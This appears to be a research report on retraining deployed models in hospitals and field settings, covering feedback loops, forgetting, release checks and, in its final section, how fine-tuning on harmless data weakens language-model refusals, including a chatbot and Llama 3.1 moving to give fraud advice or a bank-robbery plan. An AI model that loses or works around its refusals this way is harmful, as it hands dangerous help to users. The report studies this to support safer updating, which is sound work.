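The drop after one round is surprisingly large for so few changed outcomes. The simulation also changed 1% of low-scoring survivors to deaths, to represent patients whom staff neglect because the model rates them as safe. If about one patient in ten dies, this changes roughly as many outcomes as the 5% setting does. Vaid and colleagues report that retraining impairs a model even with little or no neglect, but their main figures include both effects. In the published version of the study, specificity fell by 9% to 39% in relative terms after one retraining, according to ACP Internist's *AI predictive models shown to be potentially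 unreliable over time* (2023).

Using one model can also make models that a hospital trains later less accurate. In another simulation, Vaid and colleagues simulated the use of a model that predicts kidney injury, then trained a new model to predict deaths. Of the 1,074 deaths in the new model's training data, 404 followed a kidney injury. When the kidney model's alerts prevented half of the injuries it had correctly predicted, 185 of those deaths no longer occurred in the data, and the new model's specificity fell from 0.63 to 0.54. A team that retrains one model therefore needs to know which other models have influenced its patients' care.

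When both models ran at once, acting on one model's alert changed the patient's condition and made the other's prediction out of date. This invalidated 259 of 23,053 predictions when staff acted on 10% of alerts, and 12,803 when they acted on 75%.

### Predictions that make themselves true

The loop runs in the opposite direction when a bad prognosis leads staff to withhold treatment. *Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare* (Adam, Chang and colleagues, 2020) simulates a model that wrongly predicts some deaths. A doctor who trusts such a prediction gives the patient palliative care, the patient dies, and the death becomes a training label that seems to confirm the prediction.

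When doctors always trusted the model, its false-positive rate climbed with every update. In one test the AUC, a measure of how well a model ranks patients by risk, stayed stable, so a hospital that monitored only the AUC would have missed the problem. Adam and colleagues call this a worst-case analysis, and the false-positive rate rose more slowly when doctors sometimes relied on their own judgement. They also found that a model trained on data up to 1997 and never updated outperformed one updated every year with the feedback loop present. The comparison is not quite equal, because they scored the updated model against the altered labels.

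*Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta et al., 2025) gives a hypothetical example about ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to blood outside the body. A model predicts that a transplant patient with severe lung failure has a 9% chance of survival, but the hospital offers ECMO only when the predicted chance is above 10%. The patient dies without it. After retraining on several years of such deaths, the model predicts a 0% chance, even if ECMO has improved in the meantime.

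### Why accuracy after deployment can mislead

An accurate model can still harm patients. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) describes a cancer centre that reserves radiotherapy for patients with the longest predicted survival. Fast-growing tumours shorten survival but respond better to radiotherapy, so the centre withholds treatment from the patients who would benefit most. These patients die sooner, and the model separates short from long survivors better than before.

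The same paper proves that, under simplified assumptions, a model whose predicted risks match observed outcomes both before and after deployment is useless for treatment decisions. If using the model had changed any group's outcomes, its predictions would no longer match them.

This can mislead anyone testing a local update. In the 100-patient example, a held-out test set from the same months would also show a 20% deterioration rate, so the dangerous new model would pass and the safe old one would fail. *Validation is not enough* warns that an early warning score can change the outcomes a hospital later uses to audit it.

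In simulations, Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026, *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*) raised the probability of treatment by 16 percentage points while the model's real performance stayed the same. This made the model's apparent sensitivity, the share of true cases it catches, wrong by about 40% in relative terms, and the apparent share of alerts that were correct wrong by about 65%.

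### When repeated retraining settles down

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, study the general case, in which predictions influence the outcomes they are meant to predict. Let *D*(*θ*) be the distribution of data that results from using a model with weights *θ*. Each round of retraining chooses

*θ*ₜ₊₁ = the *θ* that minimises Risk(*θ*, *D*(*θ*ₜ))

where Risk is the average error, so each model is the best fit to the data that its predecessor helped to produce. A model is at a stable point if retraining on its own data gives the same model back.

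*Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) lists three conditions under which retraining converges to a single stable point:

- The error is strongly convex, which means that it curves upward everywhere by at least some amount *γ* as the weights change.
- The error is smooth, so its slope changes no faster than a rate *β* as the weights or the data change.
- The data respond weakly enough to the model. If *ε* is the most that the data distribution can shift per unit of change in the weights, then *ε* must be less than *γ*/*β*.

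If any condition fails, there is no guarantee of convergence. Large neural networks generally fail the first.

Suppose doctors in the 100-patient example adjust the intensity of treatment to the score *s*, so that the risk of deterioration becomes 0.40 − 0.5*s*. Repeated retraining moves the score from 40% to 20%, 30%, 25% and 27.5%, until it settles near 26.7%. The third condition holds because *ε* is 0.5 and, for squared error, *γ*/*β* is 1. With a fixed treatment threshold of 30%, a tiny change in the score can switch treatment on or off and move the risk between 40% and 20%. No finite *ε* bounds such a jump, which is why the model in the earlier example kept alternating.

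A stable score can still be wrong. Here it settles at 26.7%, below the untreated risk of 40%, so doctors give milder treatment and about 27 of the 100 patients deteriorate instead of 20. *Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating* (Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues, 2022) makes the same objection. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) shows the effect in a simulated recommender system, where recommending an item made people more likely to choose it. The model began unbiased, but after about 10,000 steps its estimates of people's underlying interest had settled about 0.2 too high for one group and 0.2 too low for another.

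### Crews that confirm only what the model shows them

A drone crew creates a similar loop when it retrains a detector on its own confirmed detections. Suppose 100 missile launchers pass, 50 in the open and 50 under nets. The model finds 45 of the open ones and 15 of the netted ones, and the crew confirms all 60. Only a quarter of the launchers in the new dataset have nets, although half of those that passed did. The 40 launchers the model missed are either absent from the dataset or, if they appear in saved frames, treated as background.

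The crew would have trouble noticing this. The confirmed data includes only launchers that the old model found, so the old model appears to detect 100% of launchers when the true figure is 60%. The crew also sees and rejects false alarms, so retraining can reduce those. The updated model may therefore seem better to the crew while missing at least as many netted launchers as before.

Police forces face the same difficulty if they send patrols where past patrols discovered crime. In a 2018 mathematical model by Ensign and colleagues, summarised by Adam and colleagues, one area has slightly more crime than another. If the police assign patrols using only the crimes that patrols discover, all the patrols eventually go to the area with more crime. An office could create a milder version of this problem by retraining a language model on sent emails, many of which the model drafted. *Data Feedback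 Loops* (2023) raises the same concern about internet datasets in which model outputs replace human labels.

To find the missing launchers, someone has to look where the model detected nothing. Random checks are slow when targets are rare, as in the roundabout test, but reports from ground patrols or a second sensor might reveal some of the misses with less effort.

### Recording alerts and treatments

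A hospital without data scientists could start by recording every alert, whether staff acted on it, and what treatment followed. Vaid and colleagues strongly recommend this kind of tracking. Without these records, nobody can later tell which outcomes the model influenced, though the records alone don't correct the model.

Adding "received treatment" as an input can backfire because staff tend to treat the sickest patients. Suppose 50 of the 100 flagged patients would have a 60% risk of deteriorating without treatment, and the other 50 would have a 20% risk. Staff treat only the sicker group and halve its risk to 30%. The records then show that 30% of treated patients deteriorated, compared with 20% of untreated ones, and a model trained on these records could associate treatment with higher risk. Ansari and colleagues warn of this effect. *From Static Risk to Dynamic Trajectories* (2026)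 likewise finds that models which handle treatments as ordinary inputs can forecast well under usual care but become unreliable when predicting outcomes under different care.

Another option is to drop patients whose care the model influenced. In the simulation by Adam and colleagues, dropping everyone the model had flagged worked almost as well as removing exactly the wrong labels. But in the study by Vaid and colleagues, neither dropping patients nor adding an input fully restored performance. Dropping flagged patients also removes most of the new examples of serious illness, so the hospital would need older data to train the model on such cases. Keeping only the flagged patients who went untreated doesn't solve the problem, since staff may have left them untreated because they looked less ill.

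### Withholding some alerts at random

The most direct way to learn the untreated risk is to withhold the model's output for a randomly chosen group of patients, the holdout set, and retrain on that group alone. These patients still receive ordinary care, and doctors may spot some of the danger without the model. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues propose this method and illustrate it with a score for pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy that aspirin can help prevent.

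The ethical objection is that some patients lose a warning that could have protected them. Ansari and colleagues point out that withholding alerts becomes harder to defend once staff rely on the model and it becomes the standard of care. In the 100-patient example, estimating the 40% risk to within ten percentage points would mean withholding alerts for a little over 90 high-risk patients. If doctors noticed nothing without the alert, about 18 of these patients would deteriorate because it was withheld.

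Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues reply that other methods of updating spread the harm across everyone. A hospital that retrained on the distorted records would cause 20 avoidable deteriorations in every 100 such patients until someone noticed. They also prove, under simplifying assumptions, that the total harm from their method can grow as slowly as *N*^(2/3) for *N* patients. Eight times as many patients would then mean about four times the harm, so the harm per patient would be higher at a small hospital.

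That argument depends on the true risks changing over time. If they are steady, the hospital can keep the old model, and withholding alerts harms people for little gain. A small hospital could run the random selection itself, but it should first get an ethics review and have a statistician set the size of the group.

A better time to collect outcomes that a new model has not influenced is before staff start using it. *Generating Real‐World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems* describes silent deployment, in which the model runs on local patients but staff do not see its output. The model does not influence outcomes during this period, and no patient loses an alert that staff already relied on.

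### Estimating the untreated outcome

Ansari and colleagues avoid withholding alerts by estimating what would have happened without the model. Their correction is

corrected risk = observed risk among flagged patients − (model's effect on the overall rate ÷ share of patients flagged)

Suppose the 100 flagged patients come from a ward of 1,000, and none would have been treated without an alert. Treatment lowers their risk by 20 percentage points, so the model lowers the ward's overall rate by 2 points. The corrected risk is 0.20 − (−0.02 ÷ 0.10), or 0.40, which is their true risk without treatment.

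The correction is only as accurate as the estimate of the treatment's effect. If the hospital believed treatment lowered the risk by 10 points, it would calculate 30% instead of 40%. The method also assumes that the researchers have measured every factor that affects both treatment and outcome, which no test can confirm.

A hospital might estimate the effect of its alerts by comparing patients just above the alert threshold with similar patients just below it. *Designing a quasi-experiment to study the clinical impact of adaptive risk prediction* (2025) adapts this approach to models that change during the study, when earlier patients' outcomes affect later patients' treatment. A ward could not use either method without specialists.

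### Keeping old data and old models

Data from before deployment show the risk without the model's influence. Adam and colleagues found that including these data in retraining slowed the rise in false positives, while updating on only the latest batch was the worst choice. Khorsandi, Gupta and Mofakhami (2024), in *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction*, prove that reusing data from earlier rounds makes retraining settle in a wider range of cases. But it may still settle on the wrong risk, and new records gradually outnumber the old ones. Combining 100 old patients at 40% risk with 100 new ones at 20% gives an estimate of 30%. With 300 new ones, the estimate falls to 25%, below the alert threshold.

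Scotland's health service met this problem when it updated SPARRA, a national score that predicts emergency hospital admissions. Family doctors could see version 3 scores and act on them while the training data for version 4 accumulated. *Development and assessment of a machine learning tool for predicting emergency admission* (Liley, Bohner and colleagues, 2024) therefore proposed showing doctors the higher of the two scores. This slightly reduced accuracy but guarded against underestimating risk. In the 100-patient example, doctors would see the old 40% instead of the new 20%, and the alerts would continue.

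A hospital without data scientists could use this rule if its software can run both models, but the rule suits only models whose high scores lead to more care. In the ECMO example, showing the higher of the two predicted risks of death would keep excluding the same patients.

Such a hospital could also wait a while before retraining the model. Liley and colleagues trained a test version of SPARRA on data up to May 2014 and found no significant loss of performance when they gave it fresh patient data at five later dates, the last in May 2017. But this result comes from one national score in a fairly steady period, and a new scanner or an epidemic could make an old model unreliable much sooner.

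## Skills lost in a local update and the tests that show it

A local update can damage a model's existing skills even when every label is correct and the old model has not influenced the data. For example, if a hospital retrains its X-ray model on 500 portable-scanner images, the model may become less accurate on images from the old scanner. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting. It happens because old and new skills share the same weights, so training on new examples can change weights that the old skills depend on.

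### How new training overwrites old skills

Consider a toy model with two weights. It calculates a pneumonia score from two features of an X-ray, the texture of the lung and the greyness of the whole image:

score = *w*₁ × texture + *w*₂ × greyness

On the old scanner, a typical pneumonia image has a texture of 1 and a greyness of 1. With both weights at 0.5, it scores 1, which is correct. The portable scanner's images are greyer, so the same patient's image has a greyness of 2 and scores 1.5. Fine-tuning on the portable image alone corrects its score to 1 by lowering the texture weight to 0.4 and the greyness weight to 0.3, but the old scanner's image then scores only 0.7.

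Weights of 1 and 0 would have worked for both scanners, because the model would then ignore greyness. Training on both images reaches those weights, but training on the new image alone stops at the first weights that fit that image.

Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016), in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, argue that many settings of a large network's weights perform equally well, so a setting that suits both the old task and the new one probably exists near the old setting. Ordinary training does not search for it. When they trained a network this way on ten Atari games in turn, it never learned to play more than one.

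Language models can lose skills too. *A Language Model for Pediatric Occupational Therapy Documentation* reports that several models began to ignore instructions after further training on clinical notes. The paper suggests that the training data lacked variety, because it consisted of finished notes with no instructions. Further training can also make a model less likely to refuse harmful requests.

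### Replay and elastic weight consolidation

The simplest remedy for lost skills is replay, which mixes old examples into the new training data. *Re-Training of Convolutional Neural Networks for Glottis Segmentation in Endoscopic High-Speed Videos* compared training with and without replay on videos of the throat. Tuning on new videos alone improved results on those videos but slightly reduced accuracy on the original ones. Retraining on old and new videos together improved results on both.

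Operators usually can't do this, because the vendor keeps the original data. *Machine learning generalizability across healthcare settings* (Yang, Soltan and Clifton, 2022) assumes that a hospital adopting another hospital's model receives neither the training data nor the data-preparation settings derived from it. A hospital may not even have its own old images, because privacy, storage and governance rules can limit what it keeps (*What to Preserve, Where to Adapt*, 2026).

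Elastic weight consolidation (EWC), which Kirkpatrick and colleagues introduced, does not need the old examples during the update. It adds a penalty for moving weights that mattered to the old task:

*L*(*w*) = *L*_new(*w*) + Σᵢ (*λ*/2) *F*ᵢ (*w*ᵢ − *w*ᵢ\*)²

Here *L*_new is the error on the new data, *w*ᵢ\* is the old value of weight *i*, and *λ* sets how much the old task counts relative to the new one. *F*ᵢ, the Fisher information, estimates how sharply the old task's error would rise if weight *i* changed. The penalty pulls each weight back towards its old value, and pulls harder on weights that matter more to the old task.

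Suppose the new data alone would move a weight by 1, with error ½(shift − 1)². With the penalty, the weight moves by 1/(1 + *λF*ᵢ). If *λ* is 1, a weight that is important to the old task (*F*ᵢ = 9) moves by only 0.1, while a less important one (*F*ᵢ = 0.1) moves by 0.91. Kirkpatrick and colleagues also tried penalizing every weight equally, which reduced forgetting but kept the network from learning the new task properly.

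Calculating *F* requires the old data, but the vendor could do it once and ship the result. *F* has one number per weight, so the file would be about as large as the model. The hospital would still have to choose *λ*, and without old examples it could not check whether that value protected the old skills.

It is unclear how well elastic weight consolidation (EWC) works on medical images. Loke, Quadri and colleagues (2025) replicated the original EWC paper under the same title, *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*. They confirmed that EWC greatly reduces forgetting on altered images of handwritten digits, though it slightly impairs new learning. In *Federated Continual Learning for Privacy-Preserving Hospital Imaging Classification* (2026), a chest X-ray model trained on successive tasks dropped nearly 10 points on the first one. EWC reduced the drop to about 4 points, and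 a method that added a form of replay reduced it to about 2.

Kumari, Bozorgpour and colleagues (2025), in *Domain-incremental white blood cell classification with privacy-aware continual learning*, found almost no benefit. They trained models on datasets from four centres, one after another, to recognise three types of white blood cell, and then measured average accuracy across all four datasets. The models included ResNet50, pretrained on everyday photographs, and UNI, pretrained on pathology images.

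| Training method | ResNet50 | UNI |
|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 60% | 80% |
| EWC | 62% | 81% |
| Replay of 40 stored examples | 69% | 86% |
| Replay of synthetic examples | 78% | 90% |
| All four datasets together | 88% | 93% |

With plain fine-tuning, ResNet50's accuracy on earlier datasets fell by an average of 35 percentage points after later training. Kumari and colleagues had frozen the main body of each model and trained only the final layers, so limiting which weights can change does not by itself prevent forgetting. Their comparison may understate how well elastic weight consolidation (EWC) works, because they took its penalty strength from earlier work but tuned the equivalent setting for their own method.

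Their own method, the synthetic replay in the table, might suit a vendor that can't share patient images. It stores 40 points that summarise the features of past images, generates new feature sets around them, and has the old model label the results. The vendor could ship the points with the model, but they remain valid only while the main body of the model stays frozen.

Separate adapters are another option. *CARL-CXR* (2026) kept one adapter for each of two chest X-ray collections, and performance on the first fell by only 0.012 after training on the second. But when images came without a source label, the system identified the correct collection only 75% of the time. A hospital that knows which scanner took an image could avoid that problem by selecting the adapter itself.

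### Gains and losses at hospitals

Local training can help a great deal. *Prediction across healthcare settings* tested models that predict which emergency patients will be admitted. Models trained at the hospital that used them had AUCs of 0.87 to 0.94, compared with 0.62 to 0.85 for models from another site (0.5 is chance). In *Generalization, Cross-ICU Transfer, and Explainability of a Mortality and Time-to-Discharge Framework*, an American intensive-care model scored 0.489 on patients in Amsterdam, no better than chance, so it was useless there without retraining. Retraining it on local data raised the score to 0.974, although the test covered the period close to the outcome, when death is presumably easier to predict.

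Moving a model's decision threshold, which can't cause forgetting as fine-tuning can, sometimes achieves most of the same gain. Yang and colleagues tested COVID-19 screening models from each of four NHS trusts at the others, aiming to catch 85% of cases. At one trust, the unchanged models caught 67% on average. Moving the threshold raised this to 79%, and fine-tuning raised it to 80%. At another trust, the three figures were 71%, 88% and 86%. Fine-tuning also ranked patients slightly better, adding 0.01 to 0.02 to the AUC.

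Fine-tuning on a very small dataset can make a model less accurate. Gao, Hart and Sullivan (2026), in *Cross-Device Transfer of a Hospital-Trained Fetal Head Circumference Model*, adapted a hospital ultrasound model to a $1,350 handheld probe. Fine-tuning on two local images significantly increased the error. The error fell with more images from four upwards, but no set of up to 27 significantly beat the unmodified model. Changing how the software prepared the images reduced the error far more. The average error was 49 mm when each image was squashed into the shape the network expected, and 16 mm when its proportions were preserved. The test set of 18 patients may have been too small to show a modest benefit from fine-tuning, but an operator should probably check the image settings before retraining.

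Few of these studies also check what the tuned model lost. Yang and colleagues named forgetting as a risk but did not measure it. Kulkarni, Sherkhane and colleagues (2023) measured both gains and losses in *Comparing the performance of a deep learning-based lung gross tumour volume segmentation*. Their model, trained on Dutch scans, outlines lung tumours for radiotherapy. Tuning it on 94 patients at an Indian hospital improved its overlap with an expert's outline by 14 percentage points on 103 other patients there.

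On a Dutch test set of about 20 patients, median overlap rose from 0.68 to 0.71, while median precision, the share of the outlined area that really was tumour, fell from 0.86 to 0.79. Neither change was significant. Kulkarni and colleagues had capped the length of training to guard against forgetting, and this may have worked, but 20 patients are too few to rule out a moderate loss.

"Local" is a loose term. *Against reflexive recalibration* notes that patients in London probably differ more from those in North East England than from those in Paris, so a model tuned for a whole hospital group may still fit one of its hospitals badly.

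### Losses for particular groups of patients

An update can improve the average while harming a minority. Suppose a hospital tests a new model on 910 men and 90 women. If accuracy rises by 2 percentage points for men and falls by 10 for women, overall accuracy still rises by 0.9 points.

Davis, Dorn and colleagues (2025), in *Emerging algorithmic bias*, studied how updates affect different patient groups, using records of 1.7 million operations on US veterans, 91% of them on men. Their models predicted death, readmission and pneumonia within 30 days of surgery, and a monitoring system updated each model when its predictions drifted. For readmission, the updates returned the accuracy gap between women and men to roughly its original size. For pneumonia, accuracy had declined faster for Black patients than for White patients, and the updates helped both groups without closing the gap. The updates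 also improved the pneumonia model's predicted risks more for men than for women, leaving a wider gap between the sexes than in the model without updates.

Those updates only recalibrated the models' outputs. Retraining changes more, and its effects on particular groups may be harder to foresee. In *Subgroup performance analysis of adaptation strategies for chest X-ray foundation models*, Gupta, Stanley and De Sousa Ribeiro (2026) added three kinds of small trainable module to a frozen X-ray model and compared results for eight conditions by race, sex and imaging view. More expressive modules could improve accuracy, but their effect on fairness varied unpredictably across conditions, so a good result for pneumonia is weak evidence of fairness for collapsed lung.

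### Models built by clinicians who do not code

In 2019 Faes and colleagues published an early trial in which clinicians without coding experience built medical image classifiers. The approach has since spread in eye care, and *Comparing code-free and bespoke deep learning approaches in ophthalmology* (Wong, O'Byrne and colleagues, 2024) reviews its advantages over models designed by experts.

*Clinician-Led Code-Free Deep Learning for Detecting Papilledema and Pseudopapilledema* (Shenoy, Samra and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer trial, in which a clinical team with little coding experience uploaded 813 eye images from 289 patients to three commercial platforms. Papilloedema is a swelling of the optic nerve caused by pressure in the skull, and harmless deposits can look similar. The best model had an AUC of 0.90 for papilloedema. Two of the models each misclassified 2 of 65 papilloedema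 images as normal, and the third misclassified 6.

On the same data, Amazon's model caught 92% of severe cases when separating severe from milder swelling, while the other two platforms' models caught 65%. An operator who tried only one platform would not have seen this difference. The team also chose platforms that let them keep all of a patient's images together in either the training data or the test data, a precaution many beginners might miss. They evaluated the models with a custom script, so the work was not entirely code-free.

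*Code-Free Automated Machine Learning for Referable Glaucoma Classification From Retinal Fundus Photographs* reports 92.5% precision and recall for another model built without code. Neither that figure nor the results from Shenoy and colleagues come from an outside hospital. *A clinically applicable and generalizable deep learning model for anterior mediastinal tumors* offers stronger evidence, because the model, which clinicians built on a no-code platform for rare chest tumours, performed well on 164 scans from 121 institutions that contributed no training data. The clinicians had 711 cases from 136 institutions, more variety than one ward could collect.

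These trials show that people who don't code can build good classifiers, at least when they know the medicine and choose the data carefully. But the participants built new models for research instead of updating one already in use, so the trials don't show what an operator's update would make a model forget.

Coding agents can now do the engineering for an operator, but the models they build can misstate probabilities. In *Auto-MD-bench* (Zhou, Zou and colleagues, 2026), four AI agents built models for 15 medical prediction tasks. The two best agents beat simple baseline models on 14 tasks, but their models' predicted risks were about three times as far from the true rates as the baselines' were. Much of the error came from models that reported a patient's rank as a probability. A rank of 0.9 means the patient is at higher risk than 90% of the others, not that the patient has a 90% risk.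 If ranks are evenly spread, a hospital that alerts doctors when the reported risk reaches 30% would flag 70% of its patients.

The agents optimized for the target they were given, which rewarded ranking. When Zhou and colleagues changed the target for one diabetes task to reward accurate probabilities as well, the average calibration error fell from 0.172 to 0.016 with no loss in ranking. All four agents used the same language model, Qwen3.8 Flash, and a stronger model might have detected the problem without prompting. The agents compared performance by age or sex in only 6 of 168 runs.

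### Why a quick local test misleads

Suppose the retrained X-ray model gets 30 out of 30 test cases right. If its true error rate is *p* and the cases are independent, the chance of a perfect score is (1 − *p*)³⁰, which is still 5% when *p* is 9.5%. The perfect score therefore shows, with 95% confidence, only that the error rate is below about 10%. Showing with the same confidence that it is below 1% takes about 300 cases without an error.

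The test cases must also be independent. Thirty frames of one missile launcher amount to roughly one case, and one correct answer is consistent with almost any error rate. Testing on frames from the training footage also inflates the score, as happened with Venkat and Anjali's thermal detector. *Realistic Performance Estimation in Small-Cohort Deep Learning and Machine Learning* reports that commercial code-free platforms do not publish how they divide the data, so an operator may have no way to check for this.

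Retraining and retesting a model several times makes a lucky pass more likely. A model with a 10% error rate has about a 4% chance of a perfect score on a 30-case test. An operator who retrains ten times and keeps the best version has about a 35% chance of seeing at least one perfect score, if the versions make their errors independently.

As with the launcher detector, a test with equal numbers of sick and healthy patients hides how many of the alarms will be false in practice. Suppose a model catches 90% of patients with a collapsed lung and wrongly flags 5% of the others. If 1% of the ward's patients have a collapsed lung, the model will raise 90 true alarms and 495 false ones for every 10,000 patients, so only about 15% of its alarms will be real.

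A local test contains only local cases, so the 500 portable-scanner images can show whether the hospital got the improvement it wanted, but not whether the model got worse on images from the old scanner.

### A workable release check

A sound check needs data from outside the update and a comparison with the old model. The vendor is best placed to supply the outside data. It can keep a test set that no customer sees, run each locally changed model on it, and report the scores. To rule out an error rate above 1% in a category, the vendor would need about 300 varied examples, and it would have to pay experts to label them and replace them as equipment changes. Customers would also have to send in their models, which an isolated unit can't do. Putting a sealed copy of the test set in the retraining kit would solve that, provided the kit limits the number of attempts. The vendor's test set doesn't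 cover what is specific to the site, such as the new scanner.

The hospital therefore also needs its own held-out test set, with no patient in both the training and test data. Experts need time to label the test set, and using existing records as labels instead is risky. Gao and colleagues found that for 10 of their 28 ultrasound images, the hospital's recorded measurement differed from a manual tracing by more than 10%, which they took to mean that the record did not belong to the image. Small hospitals may also have too few patients. *Community medical centers struggle to produce well-calibrated clinical prediction models* reports that two of three sites in a hospital network had too few to meet guidelines for adapting a model locally.

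For both test sets, the regression test should list the cases that the old model got right and the new one gets wrong. Suppose the old model was right on 180 of 200 images and the new one is right on 182. The new model might have fixed 2 errors and caused none, or fixed 16 and caused 14. If most of those 14 images came from the old scanner, the model has forgotten some of what it had learned about reading that scanner's images.

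The test should then break the results down by group. *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 1)*, guidance published in the BMJ, advises researchers to look for groups in which a model does badly instead of relying on one overall score. *Development and validation of artificial intelligence models for early detection*, a study of infection after surgery, gives a practical list. After retraining at three hospitals, its team compared results by sex, age, urgency, surgical speciality and type of operation, among other things. Software can do this with almost no extra work once the labels exist, but results for small groups are noisy. With 50 patients in a group and a true accuracy of 90%, chance alone will often shift the score by 4 percentage points. The comparison also misses any group that nobody recorded.

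Next, the new model can run beside the old one, with staff seeing only the old model's output. This catches problems that a clean test set would not reveal, such as missing values or a wrongly rotated image. *Machine Learning–Based Prediction Models for Different Clinical Risks in Different Hospitals* describes a simpler version, which feeds logged requests from one hospital to models from other hospitals without installing them. A drone crew could run a similar test with recorded footage.

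The main drawback of a silent run is the time it takes. A ward that X-rays 200 patients a day, of whom 1% have a collapsed lung, needs 15 days to see 30 such patients and 150 days to see 300. Staff can save effort by reviewing only cases where the models disagree, but they will then miss the errors that both models make. If the old model's alerts have already changed treatment, the recorded outcomes will make this comparison misleading too.

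The hospital should write down its release threshold before it sees any results. It might require a gain of at least 5 points on the portable scanner, a loss of no more than 1 point on the vendor's set, and a senior clinician's review of every newly missed emergency. Setting the numbers takes only a meeting, but strict limits on noisy scores will block some good updates. With ten small groups, at least one will probably look worse by chance, so the hospital should respond to such a result with more testing instead of rejecting the model outright.

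The model needs continued checks after release. *Medical machine learning operations* suggests that experts label a small random sample of cases by hand and compare the model's performance with a preset limit. A hundred cases a month would give a fair estimate of the false-alarm rate. But at 1% prevalence, only about one of those patients would have a collapsed lung, which is far too few to estimate how often the model misses the condition. Reports from doctors who find a collapsed lung that the model missed would help fill that gap.

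Rolling back to the old model limits the damage when these checks fail. The operator needs a saved copy of that model and its threshold and image-preparation settings, since old weights with new settings may behave like neither version. Storing the copy costs little, and a practice run would show whether staff can make the switch. Rollback can't undo decisions that people made on the new model's advice. It also brings back the old model's weaknesses, which may be serious if conditions have changed.

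Few wards could do all of this alone. People interviewed for Health Education England's *Local validation* doubted that every health setting could sustain the work, and warned that clinicians may not welcome being "gatekeepers" of AI without specialist training. They suggested giving the work to local specialists, such as clinical scientists, or to central bodies. For a soldier with an hour and no network connection, the realistic minimum is a sealed vendor test, a comparison with the old model on recorded footage, and a quick way to switch back.

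### Experimental evidence and field incidents

The evidence for forgetting after local updates comes from experiments in which researchers tuned models on stored data and measured what changed. In most cases, they never used the tuned model on a patient. None of these studies documents a field failure that an operator caused by retraining a deployed model. Incident databases, unpublished hospital reviews or military records may contain such cases.

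The nearest real incident that Davis and colleagues cite was caused by a change in patients, not retraining. Early in the coronavirus pandemic, a sepsis model began to produce 43% more alerts, and its users temporarily switched it off. The case therefore supports monitoring and, if anything, timely updates.

The lack of documented failures is only weak evidence that operator retraining is safe. The tools for soldiers are new, and the published hospital examples mostly involve research teams. A failure would also be hard to recognise. If a retrained model misses a collapsed lung in an image from the old scanner, staff see an ordinary missed diagnosis. They can trace it to the update only if someone kept the old model and ran it on the same image.

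## Weaker refusals after fine-tuning on harmless data

A language model can lose safety behaviour in a local update even when every training example is harmless. For example, an office might fine-tune a chatbot on a thousand ordinary customer questions and find that it now gives advice on fraud that it used to refuse to give. The problem affects only models that answer in words, because others, such as launcher detectors and X-ray classifiers, never refuse requests.

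### How safety tuning produces a refusal

A language model writes an answer one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. At each step it scores every possible next token, and a higher score means a higher probability. The probability of a whole answer *y* to a request *x* is the product of these steps:

*p*(*y* | *x*) = *p*(*y*₁ | *x*) × *p*(*y*₂ | *x*, *y*₁) × *p*(*y*₃ | *x*, *y*₁, *y*₂) × …

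In safety tuning, the vendor trains the model on harmful requests paired with refusals, which makes it more likely to refuse. Many vendors then train it on pairs of answers, rewarding the one that raters prefer. The opening tokens of an answer have the most influence, because every later token depends on them. An answer that starts with "I can't" will most likely continue as a refusal, and one that starts with "Here are" as a list of instructions.

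Suppose that for a harmful request, the vendor's model scores a refusing opening at 5 and a helpful opening at 4, so it refuses. The office then trains the model on customer questions that all have helpful answers. If this raises the score of helpful openings by 1.5 for every kind of request, the helpful opening will score 5.5 and the model will comply with the harmful request, even though the refusing opening still scores 5. Nothing in the training corrects this shift, because the office's data contain no refusals.

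### The attack success rate

Researchers usually measure this weakening with the attack success rate, the share of harmful test requests that a model complies with. A model that gives unsafe answers to 33 of 330 harmful requests has a rate of 10%, and a lower rate is safer. The "attack" is often just a plain question, with no attempt to trick the model.

The measured rate of harmful answers depends on how researchers judge them. Some count any answer that lacks a stock refusal phrase such as "I'm sorry", while others ask a second language model whether the answer is harmful. In *Safety Offset Learning*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested one tuned model that used no refusal phrase in 94% of its answers to harmful requests, but a judge model gave the same answers an average harm score of only 2.8 on a scale from 1 to 5. Rates from different papers are therefore only loosely comparable.

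### The first clear demonstration

Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) provided the first clear evidence that harmless data can weaken refusals, in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*. They collected 330 harmful requests in 11 categories that OpenAI and Meta prohibit, and had GPT-4 score the harmfulness of each answer from 1 to 5. Their harmfulness rate counts only answers that scored 5.

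"Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!" reports the effects of fine-tuning OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and Meta's Llama 2 (the chat version with 7 billion parameters) on Alpaca and Dolly, two public collections of everyday instructions and answers. Employees of the software company Databricks wrote Dolly, so it is reasonably representative of office data. One pass through Alpaca raised the harmfulness rate from 5.5% to 31.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3% to 16.1% for Llama 2. With Dolly, the rate rose from 4.5% to 23.9% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.6% to 12.1% for Llama 2.

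The Llama 2 training used the officially recommended settings, so a careful user could have had the same result. Refusals about malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning weakened more than others in every case shown, so a quick check with a few questions about weapons could miss much of the damage.

### Which harmless data weaken refusals

Both of those models are old, but the effect persists in newer ones. *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (Cao, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) reports the broadest test, which covered 138 fine-tuned versions of eight open-weight models with 8 to 32 billion weights. In 84 of those versions, the share of harmful requests the model complied with rose by at least 10 percentage points.

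The type of data made a large difference. In seven of the models, tuned with LoRA on 1,600 examples, Alpaca weakened refusals in all 21 runs, Dolly in 18 and a collection of coding instructions in 15. Medical exam questions (MedQA) never weakened them, and school maths problems did so in only one model. Asked how to rob a bank, Llama 3.1 refused before tuning, began to give a plan after Alpaca, and still refused after the maths problems.

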